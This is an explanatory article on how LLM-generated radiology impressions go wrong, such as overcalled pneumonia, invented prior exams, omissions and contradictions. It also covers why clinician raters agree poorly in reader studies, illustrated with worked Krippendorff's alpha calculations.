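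A brief search in December 2026 found no results for the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on diagnosis from written imaging findings. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tested them on general clinical cases, where Claude Opus 5.5 got the diagnosis right in 90.7% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 87.4%, compared with 73.9% for GPT-5.1. The older radiology results therefore probably understate what models can now infer from text. On a stricter score, which also requires the model to take all the right clinical actions and ask every essential question, Claude Opus 5.5 got 28.8% and GPT-6 Astra 24.3%.

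## Which statements count as errors

"Probable right basal pneumonia" is an error on the summary view, because the findings in the running example don't mention an infection, but on the diagnosis view it may be what a good radiologist would write. Anyone who counts errors in generated impressions has to choose between these views first, and the choice can change the count a lot.

One way to avoid the question is to treat the radiologist's own impression as correct. *Guidance in Radiology Report Summarization* (Trienes, Youssef and colleagues, 2023) defined an error as any difference between the generated impression and the radiologist's, apart from synonyms. Six senior medical students marked errors in the impressions that four summarisation systems, all older than today's LLMs, generated for 100 chest radiograph reports. Depending on the system, only 14–22% of the impressions had no errors.

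Some of the differences, however, were harmless. In an example from the students' guidelines, the radiologist wrote that a hazy opacity might reflect developing consolidation, and the system wrote that it might be atelectasis or developing consolidation. The students had to mark atelectasis as an addition, although it is a reasonable possibility and, according to the guidelines, may be correct. Trienes and colleagues also used a program to compare such additions with the findings section. The program classified about a third of them as following from the findings and about a quarter as contradicting them. These figures are rough, since it classified only about 78% of test sentences correctly.

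Asking experts to identify unsupported statements doesn't solve the problem either. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, evaluators agreed less about invented content than about anything else they rated, even among the radiologists.

### Asking what supports a statement

A better test is to identify, for each statement in the impression, what evidence would support it at that level of certainty and which section should contain that evidence. General medical knowledge counts as support. Pneumonia can look like a patchy opacity, so "possible pneumonia" needs only the opacity as evidence. But general knowledge can't supply facts about a particular patient. A mention of a fever has to be supported by the indication, and a mention of an earlier radiograph by the comparison section, the findings or the earlier report itself.

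| Statement in the impression | Evidence it needs | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| "Right basal opacity" | The opacity | Findings |
| "Possible pneumonia" | The opacity and general medical knowledge | Findings |
| "Probable pneumonia" | Signs of infection as well | Indication |
| "Pneumonia" | Enough evidence to make the alternatives unlikely | Findings and indication |
| "New opacity" | An earlier image without it | Comparison, findings or earlier report |
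| "Repeat radiograph in six weeks" | A reason to think the result could change the patient's care | Indication, findings or a guideline |

By this test, "probable pneumonia" is warranted for the feverish patient but an overcall for the surgical one. The test allows the inferences that the diagnosis view requires, and the reader can still check each statement against a text, which is the main advantage of the summary view. Applying the test takes more medical judgement, though, because two doctors may disagree about how much evidence justifies "probable".

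Radiologists can also have evidence that they didn't write down. *ReXErr* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a real report whose findings cover an enlarged heart, a breathing tube and a feeding tube. The impression begins with "Severe acute pulmonary edema", meaning fluid in the lungs, which the findings don't mention. The radiologist presumably saw it on the image. A model given only those findings would be guessing if it wrote the same words. The guess should count as an error even if it is right, because the model would presumably write the same thing for a patient with the same findings and no edema.

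### Overcalled pneumonia

An impression of "Right basal pneumonia" goes beyond what the radiograph can show if the findings are "patchy opacity at the right lung base, no effusion". Doctors usually diagnose pneumonia from signs of infection, such as fever, cough and crackles in the chest, together with an opacity on the image. The opacity could also be due to atelectasis, aspiration, blood, fluid from a failing heart or a tumour.

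The indication can lengthen or shorten the list of possible diagnoses. *FineRadScore* (2024), a method for correcting generated reports line by line, includes an example in which a patient had recent trauma and the radiologist thought that consolidation in the right lower lung could be pneumonia, aspiration or bruising from the injury. Without the word "trauma", there would be little reason to consider bruising.

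Training reports can teach a model to diagnose pneumonia from an opacity alone, because they often leave out the reason for the diagnosis. A radiologist who knows the patient has a fever may write "opacity" in the findings and "pneumonia" in the impression. Developers have often trained models on just those two sections, as Trienes and colleagues did in their main experiments, so the model learns the diagnosis without the fever that justified it. Adding the background section improved the scores of most of the group's abstractive systems, which generate their own wording.

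Radiologists also mention pneumonia in impressions when the clinician has asked about it. Trienes and colleagues found that 11.9% of 122,500 training reports from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital, had exactly the same findings text as another report. One standard description of a normal chest occurs 753 times, with 47 different impressions. Some radiologists followed it with "No acute cardiopulmonary process" and others with "No pneumonia". The latter were probably answering a question about pneumonia, but a model that receives only the findings can't infer the question.

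Some reports also make the leap from finding to diagnosis themselves. One report used in *RadTimeline*, which traces lung findings through a patient's successive reports, contains both "minimal density at right lung base" and "Right basilar consolidation likely pneumonia", presumably in different sections. However, reports as heavily hedged as the Stanford ones that Li, Renner and colleagues analysed should make a model more likely to write "possible pneumonia", which is usually safer.

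The same kind of overcall can happen with other diseases. In *Enhancing LLMs for Impression Generation in Radiology Reports through a Multi-Agent System*, Zeng, Lyu and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3.1 write impressions with the help of ten similar past reports, and had a second copy of the model review the impressions. One patient had patchy opacities in the right upper lung, near metal coils used to block a blood vessel. Llama wrote that the opacities "likely reflect atelectasis", with aspiration and pneumonia as alternatives. In one of the retrieved reports, the radiologist had attributed very similar opacities to bleeding in the lung, but Llama didn't mention bleeding. The reviewer approved the impression because both sections described the opacities in the same way. Its instructions were to compare the findings with the impression, and didn't include checking whether anything justified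 "likely".

An overcall matters because clinicians may treat the patient for a condition they don't have. In the earlier calculation, 180 of the 240 surgical patients with an opacity did not have pneumonia. If a model wrote "right basal pneumonia" for all 240 and their doctors prescribed antibiotics each time, those 180 would take them unnecessarily. Antibiotics can cause allergic reactions and severe diarrhoea, and unnecessary use encourages resistant bacteria. They also don't treat atelectasis, which is usually managed with breathing exercises and getting the patient out of bed.

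A firm diagnosis can also lead doctors to stop looking for other causes. A blood clot in the lung arteries is a danger after surgery and sometimes produces an opacity at the lung base. A tumour can look like pneumonia too, and a doctor who believes the infection explains everything may not order the repeat radiograph that would reveal the tumour.

Failing to mention pneumonia can be worse than overcalling it, though. In another example in *FineRadScore*, a patient has neutropenic fever, which is a fever with too few of the white blood cells that fight bacteria. The generated report left out an opacity that the radiologist thought could be atelectasis or consolidation. *FineRadScore* grades this omission as urgent because the opacity might be pneumonia. A doctor might reasonably give this patient antibiotics at a 25% chance of infection. The impression should still be "possible pneumonia",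 because "pneumonia" leaves out the probability, which the doctor has to weigh against the danger.

To check for an overcall, the clinician can look for the disease in the findings and for signs of it in the indication. If neither supports the diagnosis, it is safest to read "pneumonia" as "opacity" and then examine the patient. Neither Trienes and colleagues nor Zeng and colleagues counted overcalled pneumonia separately, so it is unclear how often models make this mistake from written findings.

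### Certainty that grows or disappears

An impression can give the right diagnosis with the wrong degree of confidence. If the findings describe "a left upper lobe nodule, probably a granuloma" (a harmless remnant of old inflammation), the impression "Left upper lobe granuloma" overstates the certainty, and the patient may miss a follow-up scan. If the findings describe a displaced rib fracture, the impression "possible rib fracture" understates the certainty, and the patient may have another scan to confirm a fracture the radiologist had no doubt about.

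A model that has to be brief may drop "probably" because the sentence works without it, as in the earlier example where "suggestive of aspiration" became "Aspiration". A model trained on the reports of cautious radiologists may learn to hedge everything. In the study by Trienes and colleagues, nine of the 123 errors that the students described in their own words involved a different degree of certainty. In one, the radiologist was sure of the finding, but the system wrote that it "could represent atelectasis or pneumonia".

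Statements that something is absent can also be too certain. A radiograph may look normal early in pneumonia, so clear lungs support "no radiographic evidence of pneumonia" better than "no pneumonia". Radiologists write both after identical findings, so training on their reports does little to make a model choose the more careful version.

Checking only the facts would miss many of these errors. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* scored certainty separately from factual accuracy, and summaries with accurate facts didn't always do well on the other measures. The paper suggests sending a summary to a human if it has lost a word for severity or body region. A similar rule could cover "probable", "possible" and "cannot exclude". Without such a rule, a clinician can compare how the findings and the impression word the diagnosis,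 if the findings include one.

### Unsupported change and invented priors

In the running example, the impression might be "Unchanged right basal opacity". The findings don't mention an earlier radiograph, so "unchanged" is unsupported. If the patient has never had a radiograph before, the model has invented an earlier one. If an earlier radiograph exists but the model didn't receive it, "unchanged" could be correct by chance.

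The extra word can change the treatment. "Unchanged" may suggest an old scar that needs no treatment, while "new" points to a recent problem. If the patient is taking antibiotics, "worse" may lead the doctor to switch drugs, and "improved" may be a reason to stop them.

Models learn to make these comparisons because radiologists make them all the time, usually with the earlier image open on the screen. The findings don't always include the comparison. In MIMIC-CXR, the normal description that occurs 753 times doesn't mention an earlier image, but the impression that follows is sometimes "No significant interval change". Another description, with clear lungs and no effusion, occurs 1,033 times, and in at least one of those reports the impression is "Improving bibasilar atelectasis and decreasing bilateral effusions". A model given only that description can't tell that the patient had effusions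 before.

The model can only learn how often radiologists use words such as "unchanged". If, for example, 60% of training reports with a basal opacity call it unchanged, then "unchanged" is the model's best guess at the next word, even for a patient having their first radiograph.

Zeng and colleagues found that including examples in the prompt had a similar effect. They gave Llama 3.1 the examination type and findings for 100 chest radiographs from Massachusetts General Hospital, then manually checked each impression it wrote for conflicts with the findings. The table shows the number of conflicts of each kind and the number of impressions with at least one conflict.

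| | Finding invented or implausible | Change | Size or severity | Location | Impressions affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| With ten retrieved reports | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| With an LLM reviewer as well | 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The retrieved reports improved the style but brought in findings and comparisons from other patients, most often the word "unchanged". The reviewer removed all seven problems with invented findings but none of the six with claims about change. It treated a condition as unchanged if the findings didn't mention a change, which is wrong because the radiologist may have had no earlier study to compare with.

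*RadTimeline* cites this result as evidence that revision by an LLM does little for errors of progression. Its data come from a different task, in which a small version of Llama 3.1 extracted lung findings from single reports. Two medical students checked 155 of them and marked a finding as wrong if its presence or its change over time was incorrect. Between them they marked five findings, but never the same one. LLMs therefore seem to handle change well when they copy it from a report, but less well when they write a conclusion, which usually mentions change.

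Image-to-report systems have a much bigger problem with invented prior examinations. In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023), 43.0% of the generated reports referred to earlier examinations that the model had never received. The problem persists in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, where the model Lingshu compared one emergency case with an earlier radiograph. For the same case, another model, MedVersa, reported a collapsed lung that wasn't there.

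In *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested image-to-report systems on 22 chest examinations from a hospital in Dalian, China, with no prior examinations. Two physicians found unsupported comparisons in 20 of the 22 reports by the baseline model and in 9 of the 22 by the new system, RG-MVR. An earlier, exploratory review by clinicians had found them in 8 of 22 reports, but Fan and colleagues do not identify the system that wrote those reports. They warn against comparing the numbers from the two reviews, which used different procedures and definitions. They also could not confirm that the physicians did not know which system had written each report.

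The improvement from 20 to 9 is large enough to be interesting despite the small sample, but RG-MVR's reports were still poor. Twenty of the 22 contained at least one wrong or unsupported statement, compared with all 22 of the baseline's.

Most attempts to stop models from inventing references to prior exams change the training reports. Ramesh (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, either had GPT-3 rewrite the reports without references to priors or had a smaller model delete the words that referred to them. *Improving Medical Visual Representations* describes a blunter approach, in which the developers removed every sentence that mentioned a prior and retrained the model. This cut invented priors by 99.8%, to roughly one report in a thousand, but lowered a clinical accuracy score by 4.0%.

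*Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) instead trained an existing model to prefer reports without such references. To prepare the examples, GPT-4 sorted each line of a report by whether none, part or all of it was a comparison with a prior exam, and rewrote the mixed lines to keep only what applied to the current image. This requires care because a line like "heart size is stable" is a comparison but also describes the heart.

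These methods suit a system that never receives a prior, but they would be a bad choice for impressions in general, because doctors often order a radiograph to find out whether something has changed. A findings-to-impression system can receive the comparison section and the earlier report, and a program can flag words such as "new", "stable" and "improved" when neither those texts nor the findings support them. Such a program might have caught most of the errors that Llama's reviewer let through.

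If the findings describe an opacity as "again noted", it was there before but may have grown, so the impression needs careful wording. A clinician can check a claim of change by looking for the date of the earlier examination and then for the comparison itself. Rao and colleagues consider invented prior examinations easier to detect than false findings or omissions. But they labelled real comparisons as neutral in their data, because an algorithm can't tell whether such comparisons are accurate without more context.

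### Omissions, including those by radiologists

The patient with the metal coils also had a breathing tube, and according to the findings, its tip was near the entrance to the right main airway. A tube that goes in too far can ventilate one lung and let the other collapse, so someone may have to pull it back at once. Llama's impression was "Tubes as described above." The reviewer correctly found this consistent with the findings, but a doctor who read only the impression would not know where the tube's tip was.

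Radiologists also omit findings from their impressions. At one academic hospital, a program searched the chest CT reports from October 2009 to September 2010 for pulmonary nodules, small lumps in the lung that are occasionally early cancers. It detected nodules in the findings sections of 3,401 reports but in the impressions of only 2,162, or 36.4% fewer.

Some of these omissions were surely deliberate. A tiny nodule that hasn't changed for years may not deserve a line in the impression, so 36.4% is not an error rate. But it is high enough to cast doubt on the reference impression as a standard for completeness. A model trained on those reports would learn to leave out about a third of nodules, possibly including important ones. If a model did mention a nodule the radiologist had forgotten, comparison with the reference would count the addition as an error.

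The rates in the study by Trienes and colleagues need the same caution. Their systems omitted a finding or interpretation from the reference in 43–52% of impressions and added one in 44–57%. These rates mostly reflect differences in what the systems and the radiologists chose to include, and the human selections aren't always better. *RadTimeline* cites a 2024 evaluation by Van Veen and colleagues in which GPT-4, with examples in its prompt, wrote more complete summaries than experts did and made fewer errors.

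LLMs can omit content even when they don't have to choose what to include. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), an LLM rearranged existing reports into templates. Residents found unsupported content in 5 of 513 radiograph reports and 6 of 407 CT reports. Among the 50 radiograph reports with the lowest similarity scores, the main error was incomplete copying in 31 and invented content in 1. For CT, the numbers were 32 and 3.

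A clinician can find an omission from the impression only by reading the findings. On a busy shift, it makes sense to look first for findings that could need action soon, such as a misplaced tube, a fracture or a nodule, and check that the impression includes them.

### Contradictions of the findings

A contradiction is easier to spot because both statements are in the same report. For *ReXErr*, Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o to insert realistic errors into chest radiograph reports. In one report, the findings state that no effusion is clearly visible, but the altered impression includes "a moderate left pleural effusion". A doctor who believed the impression might put a needle into the patient's chest unnecessarily. GPT-4o also changed scarring on both sides of the chest to scarring on the right side only, but it made this change in both the findings and the impression, so comparing them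 would not reveal the error.

Contradictions often come from a missing "no", a swapped side or a changed size. In another altered report, the findings put the end of a breathing tube 4.3 mm above the point where the airway divides, but the impression had the correct distance of 4.3 cm. One likely cause is that the model attaches a detail to the wrong side or lesion when the findings mention both sides or several similar lesions.

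These errors seem to be less common than omissions. In the older systems that Trienes and colleagues tested, 5–8% of impressions had the wrong location and 6–9% the wrong severity, compared with the reference. Llama, when given retrieved reports, made one location error and one size or severity error in 100 impressions. A clinician can check the side, the size and any negation in a few seconds.

Software can also look for contradictions, and *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (2025) limits its error search to conflicts that are visible without the images. Such a search would miss the error in the case of the patient with fluid in the lungs. GPT-4o changed "Severe acute pulmonary edema" to "No pulmonary edema", but the findings don't mention oedema, so they contradict neither version.

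### Unsupported recommendations

A recommendation needs its own support, even if the diagnosis is right. In one case from Zeng and colleagues, the findings were overinflated lungs, thickened airway walls and patchy opacities. The radiologist concluded that the patient had small airways disease, such as bronchiolitis, and made no recommendation. Llama, given no examples, suggested chronic bronchitis or bronchiolitis and recommended "possible CT imaging". The report doesn't include the patient's age, but bronchiolitis mostly affects small children, and a CT scan would expose a child to radiation that doctors try to avoid.

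A model may add such advice because it sounds careful and often appears in reports. A clinician can check it by asking what the scan is meant to show and whether the result would change the treatment. Some findings are covered by published rules. *Quality Management of Pulmonary Nodule Radiology Reports Based on Natural Language Processing* (Fei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) converts the Fleischner Society's advice on lung nodules into rules that turn a written description into a follow-up recommendation. The rules were meant to generate recommendations automatically, but a hospital could also use them to check a model's advice. In some cases they would need more than the findings, because the right follow-up interval can depend on risk factors such as smoking.

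Some generated impressions also record actions that nobody took. Radiologists often note that they phoned a colleague about an urgent result, and older summarisation systems learned to produce similar notes. In the study by Trienes and colleagues, one system's impression included a statement that the referring physician had been paged at 4:45 p.m. about a new collection of air and fluid in the chest. The radiologist's impression mentioned no page and described the collection as unchanged. Across the four systems in the study, 3–8% of impressions had a recommendation or communication that was missing from the reference.

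A false record of a phone call could be more dangerous than a needless scan, because the doctors who read it may assume that someone is already dealing with the problem. A drafting system should leave statements about phone calls to the radiologist, who knows whether the call took place.

### The wrong order of importance

An impression can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a CT scan after a car accident shows a worn spine, a liver cyst and a small tear in the spleen, which could bleed. If the impression lists them in that order, a surgeon in a hurry may stop reading before reaching the tear.

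Models can pick up this order from the findings, which usually describe the body organ by organ. They may also list everything to avoid omissions, as GPT-4o did in some of the low-scoring impressions that Sorin and colleagues reviewed. The best order depends partly on the clinical question, but the tear should come first in almost any report.

To find this error, the clinician has to ask which finding needs action soonest and whether it is at the top of the impression. Checking the statements one at a time won't reveal the error. In the accident case, the clinician needs some knowledge of the patient but doesn't need to look at the images again.

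## Whether clinicians agree on a good impression

Deciding whether the evidence justifies "probable", or which finding should come first, requires medical judgement. Researchers therefore ask a few clinicians to rate generated and human impressions, then average the ratings. The average is a useful standard only if the clinicians roughly agree on what makes a good impression. If one wants a summary and another wants a diagnosis, the average may not reflect either clinician's view.

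### Radiologists and referring physicians in 2023

In *Evaluating GPT-4 on Impressions Generation in Radiology Reports* (Sun, Ong and colleagues, 2023), a senior radiologist and three residents dictated reports for 50 chest radiographs from a public collection. GPT-4 received the findings and an instruction to write a "short one-line impression" in medical vocabulary. Three radiologists, who write impressions, and two referring physicians, who read them, then rated the human and generated impressions on five-point scales for coherence, comprehensiveness, factual consistency and harmfulness.

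The radiologists rated the human impressions better on all four measures. Their main complaints about GPT-4's impressions were unsupported statements, missing information and a "certainty illusion", which presumably means that the impressions sounded more certain than the findings justified. But the referring physicians found GPT-4's impressions more coherent and less harmful. Some also thought, unlike the radiologists, that GPT-4's impressions were less likely to leave out something important.

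These ratings are out of date as evidence about GPT-4, and asking for a single line probably caused some of the omissions. The disagreement between the raters is more interesting. Clinicians can reasonably differ about coherence, because a sentence that is clear to a radiologist may not be clear to a general practitioner. It is harder to see how both groups could be right about harm. The radiologists were better able to notice an unsupported statement, while the physicians knew better what they would do after reading it.

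The certainty of a confident sentence may appeal to one group and worry the other. In the running example, "Right basal pneumonia" is easier to read and act on than a list of three possible causes, but a physician who has not looked at the radiograph might not realise that the certainty is unjustified. Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation, and two physicians are too few to represent a profession.

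### Three raters, three verdicts

Clinicians also disagreed in *Large Language Models in Summarizing Radiology Report Impressions for Lung Cancer*, which tested nine models on 100 CT, 100 PET-CT and 100 ultrasound reports from a cancer hospital in Beijing. Two thoracic surgeons and a radiologist rated the impressions by the five commercial models. The four open-source models did worse on automatic scores, and some produced truncated or repetitive text. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date too.

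One question was whether the generated impression could replace the radiologist's, rated from 1 to 5 with 3 as neutral. The strictest rater's best average for any combination of model and prompt was 2.97, on ultrasound reports. The most lenient rater's was 4.56, also on ultrasound reports. The third rater's best averages were 3.99 for CT, 3.82 for ultrasound and 3.02 for PET-CT. A hospital's decision to use any of the models could therefore depend on which rater it consulted. The paper identifies the raters only by number, so it is unclear whether the strictest was the radiologist among them.

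All three generally gave higher marks for conciseness, style and replaceability when the prompt included example reports. They used different parts of the scale but ranked the prompts similarly. Their marks are therefore enough to choose between two prompts, but not to decide whether either is good enough for patients.

Their marks also suggest that length mattered a lot to them. When the prompt for ERNIE Bot, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, included one example CT report, conciseness rose from 2.46 to 4.49 and replaceability from 2.69 to 3.54. Correctness rose only from 4.07 to 4.24, and completeness fell from 4.73 to 4.59.

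"Correctness" in this study meant agreement with the reference impression, so a better diagnosis than the reference's could have lost marks. The raters did not have the images.

### Ten clinicians and 200 cancer scans

Phadke and colleagues ran a larger comparison at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida. They took 200 CT reports, 50 at random from each of four abdominal radiologists, and compared three impressions for each:

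- the original, by the radiologist;
- one by a customised model from Rad AI, fine-tuned on two to five years of reports by the same four radiologists;
- one by GPT-4.1, a general model, whose prompt contained over a dozen rules for good impressions but no examples.

Both models received the findings, the indication and details of the imaging protocol. Rad AI sells the customised model and employs some of the paper's authors. The comparison favoured Rad AI's model because it was trained on the radiologists' own reports, while GPT-4.1 had no examples of their style. GPT-4.1 is also now several generations old.

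Ten clinicians rated the impressions without knowing the source of each one. The four original radiologists each rated their own 50 cases, at least six months after the last scan. Three other abdominal radiologists and three oncologists each rated 80 cases, and 40 cases in each group had two raters. Raters also picked a favourite impression for each case. The shares below are calculated from the differences the paper reports.

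| Favourite impression | Original | Customised model | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists | 52.5% | 43.5% | 4.0% |
| Independent radiologists | 42.5% | 43.8% | 13.8% |
| Oncologists | 30.4% | 35.8% | 33.8% |

The original radiologists almost never chose GPT-4.1's impression, and the independent radiologists seldom did. The oncologists chose it about as often as the other impressions, with no statistically significant differences. The original radiologists slightly preferred their own impressions to the customised model's, but that difference was not significant either.

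Much of the radiologists' dislike of GPT-4.1 was probably due to length. Its impressions averaged 75 words and about six separate items. The originals averaged 41 words and the customised model's 34, both with about three items. The independent radiologists' marks, out of 3, show the trade-off:

| | Original | Customised model | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 2.73 | 2.66 | 2.91 |
| Correctness | 2.80 | 2.85 | 2.88 |
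| Conciseness | 2.72 | 2.80 | 1.36 |

These radiologists considered GPT-4.1's impressions the most complete and at least as correct as the others, but seldom chose them. The original radiologists gave similar marks. The oncologists, who did not rate conciseness, found GPT-4.1's impressions slightly clearer (2.92, against 2.79 for the originals and 2.76 for the customised model's) but no more useful.

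Raters added a comment to 150 of the 680 ratings. Half the comments were about the level of detail, and only 12% were about recommendations or clinical inference. The study is therefore better evidence of how much clinicians want in an impression than of whether they accept its diagnosis.

The raters also scored the likelihood and extent of possible harm from 1 (little or none) to 3 (the worst). Every average was between 1.01 and 1.21. According to the paper's text, neither group of radiologists saw a significant difference between human and AI impressions. But in one comparison in its tables, the independent radiologists rated the extent of harm higher for the customised model (1.21) than for the originals (1.12), with a p-value of 0.03. With 42 comparisons in that table, about two would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance, so this is not good evidence that the customised model is more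 dangerous.

The low averages are not good evidence of safety either. An average can be close to 1 even when a rare error is serious, and 200 cases would probably not include an error that occurs once in a thousand reports. The raters also estimated harm from the text, and nobody followed up the patients.

### How Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement

Two raters who give almost everything full marks will agree most of the time, even if neither reads the text carefully. Phadke and colleagues therefore used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the raters' disagreement with what chance would produce. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general formula:

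$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how much the raters disagree about the same items, and $D_e$ is how much they would disagree if all their marks were randomly reassigned among the items. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A negative value means the raters agree less than they would by chance, either because they disagree systematically or because the sample is small. On a rating scale, a large gap between two marks counts as more disagreement than a small one.

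In Krippendorff's simplest example, two observers each mark ten items with a 0 or a 1. They disagree on four, so $D_o$ is 0.4. Their 20 marks consist of 14 zeros and 6 ones, and the chance that two marks drawn from those 20 are different is

$$D_e = \frac{2 \times 14 \times 6}{20 \times 19} \approx 0.442$$

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442, or about 0.095. The observers agree on 60% of the items, but that is hardly better than chance.

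Phadke and colleagues calculated alpha from the 40 cases in each group that had two raters. The alpha values for harm, which are not in the table, ranged from 0.05 to 0.12.

| Raters | Question | Alpha | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent radiologists | Conciseness | 0.67 | 0.54 to 0.76 |
| | Completeness | 0.30 | 0.09 to 0.50 |
| | Correctness | 0.03 | −0.10 to 0.16 |
| | Favourite impression | 0.03 | −0.17 to 0.23 |
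| Oncologists | Favourite impression | 0.29 | 0.05 to 0.50 |
| | Clarity | 0.05 | −0.12 to 0.23 |
| | Clinical utility | −0.09 | −0.20 to 0.01 |

The paper counts agreement below 0.67 as poor, and only conciseness reaches that threshold. Agreeing on conciseness may have been easy, since GPT-4.1's impressions were about twice as long as the others. Two radiologists could agree quite well just by noticing which impression was long.

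When choosing their favourite impression, the oncologists had no preferred source as a group, but they agreed on individual cases more often than the radiologists did. Given how often each group chose each source, an alpha of 0.29 means that two oncologists picked the same impression in roughly half of the cases, compared with a third by chance. Two radiologists did so in about 41% of cases, compared with 39% by chance. The oncologists therefore probably did have preferences, which may have depended on the patient. The radiologists mostly rejected GPT-4.1's impression and split between the other two. However, the confidence intervals overlap, so the two groups may not differ in how much they agree.

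### Legitimate differences or too many full marks

Phadke and colleagues think the low agreement probably reflects "legitimate differences in clinical judgment" and preferences rather than measurement error. They conclude that no single objective standard for a good impression exists, and that AI tools should adapt to their users. This fits the earlier results from Tie and colleagues, in which physicians rated their own impressions well above their colleagues'. The conclusion also suits a company that sells customised impressions, which doesn't make it wrong but is a good reason to consider other explanations.

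One alternative is that the raters gave too many full marks for alpha to be informative. On a three-point scale, the number of marks at each point can be calculated from the average and standard deviation. By this calculation, about 87% of the independent radiologists' marks for correctness were 3 out of 3. With marks that uneven, two radiologists would agree about 76% of the time by chance. An alpha of 0.03 therefore suggests that they gave the same mark to roughly 77% of the impressions, assuming that the 40 shared cases were typical.

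A hypothetical example shows how the mix of cases affects alpha. Suppose two radiologists decide whether each impression is correct or faulty, and each of them independently gets one in ten wrong. They agree when both are right (81% of the time) or both are wrong (1%), so they agree on 82% of impressions however many are faulty. But alpha changes a lot:

| Impressions that are really faulty | Agreement | Alpha |
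|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 |
| 5% | 82% | 0.25 |
| 1% | 82% | 0.07 |

The radiologists are equally careful in every row. When only 1% of impressions are faulty, most of the low marks they give are mistakes, and two radiologists rarely make the same mistake about the same impression. So if nearly all the impressions at Moffitt were correct, we would expect an alpha near zero for correctness.

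An experiment in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* found the same effect. When the correct answers went from evenly split to extremely uneven, alpha and two related measures fell from about 0.37 to 0.04, although the raters' true reliability hardly changed. In an extreme case from *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists gave identical labels throughout one task, and Cohen's kappa, a measure similar to alpha, could not be calculated because the labels did not vary.

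Other measures of agreement are less sensitive to uneven marks, but they don't solve the problem. In *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries*, Bentheim, Fehring and colleagues (2026) had five physicians rate 20 hospital discharge letters. Marks for language and clarity averaged 87%, with an alpha of only 0.02. Gwet's AC2, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.88 for the same marks. Bentheim and colleagues warn against taking the high AC2 at face value, because the scale may not distinguish good letters from better ones. Using AC2 for the Moffitt ratings would likewise not show whether radiologists recognise a wrong impression, because they saw so few.

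Papers can at least publish the raw percentage of agreement, as *Automatic Bone Removal in CBCT Scans of the Body Trunk* did when almost every rating was the same. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object to using that percentage alone because it is unclear what any value below 100% means. Publishing both the percentage and a reliability coefficient, with the number of ratings at each point on the scale, would let readers judge the agreement themselves.

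However, the frequency of full marks doesn't explain the disagreement about clinical utility well. By the same calculation, only about 71% of the oncologists' utility marks were 3 out of 3, so they marked impressions down fairly often, but not the same ones. The independent radiologists gave full marks for completeness more often, about 78% of the time, yet their alpha was 0.30.

The oncologists may have wanted different things. One might want the size of every tumour, for example, while another only wants to know whether the treatment is working. But they may also have understood "clinical utility" differently. Phadke and colleagues gave the raters no training or practice cases because they wanted to capture natural opinions, so a low alpha doesn't show whether the raters had different standards or interpreted the question differently.

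"Correct" is ambiguous in the same way, because people who see the impression as a summary count different statements as errors than people who see it as a diagnosis. Researchers could avoid this by asking separately whether the impression contradicts the findings and whether the diagnosis is justified.

They could also ask the same raters to mark the same impressions again a few months later, which would test what Hayes and Krippendorff call stability. If raters repeated their own marks but still differed from their colleagues, the disagreement would be real, whereas if their own marks changed too, the marks would be mostly noise. None of the three studies describes such a test.

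Clinicians seem to have different standards for length, detail and style, but there is much less evidence that they disagree about which impressions are wrong. In Tie and colleagues' study, two of the physicians independently scored impressions that four models, ranging from weak to strong, wrote for the same 20 cases. Their scores had a correlation of 0.65. Serapio and colleagues found moderate agreement on clinical accuracy among their five radiologists. Neither result is directly comparable with the alphas from Moffitt, but both suggest that physicians can agree when quality varies enough.

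The unreliable marks also weaken the main result at Moffitt, that the customised model came close to the radiologists. Random noise in the marks makes real differences between sources harder to detect, so the similar averages for correctness don't establish that the three sources were equally correct.

### What a better reader study would involve

Raters need the images, the patient's history and any earlier scans to judge the synthesis. With only the report, they can check whether the impression fits the findings, but they can't tell whether the radiologist overlooked something or whether "unchanged" is true. In *MRI2Rep* (2026), which tested an image-to-report system, two radiologists assessed 100 liver reports against the MRI images. The AI wrote 40 of the reports, but the radiologists didn't know which ones or how many. They accepted 75% and 70% of the AI reports, compared with 95% and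 100% of the originals. The paper gives a kappa of 0.97 for their agreement, which looks too high, because those percentages mean they disagreed on at least five of the 100 reports.

In a study of impressions, raters could score each case from the text alone, then again with the images and records. The change in their scores would show how much they miss when they see only the text.

#### Counting errors as well as rating quality

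An overall mark mixes accuracy with style, so raters should also identify each unsupported statement and each omission, and grade its severity. Counting errors isn't enough, since one missed tumour matters more than several clumsy phrases. *CRIMSON* (2026) uses a five-point scale based on the severity of errors, where 1 means completely wrong or dangerous, 3 means some significant errors and 4 means only minor ones. These definitions leave less to interpretation than "relatively correct". But a report gets a 5 only if it is equivalent to the reference, and a study of the synthesis would have to drop that condition.

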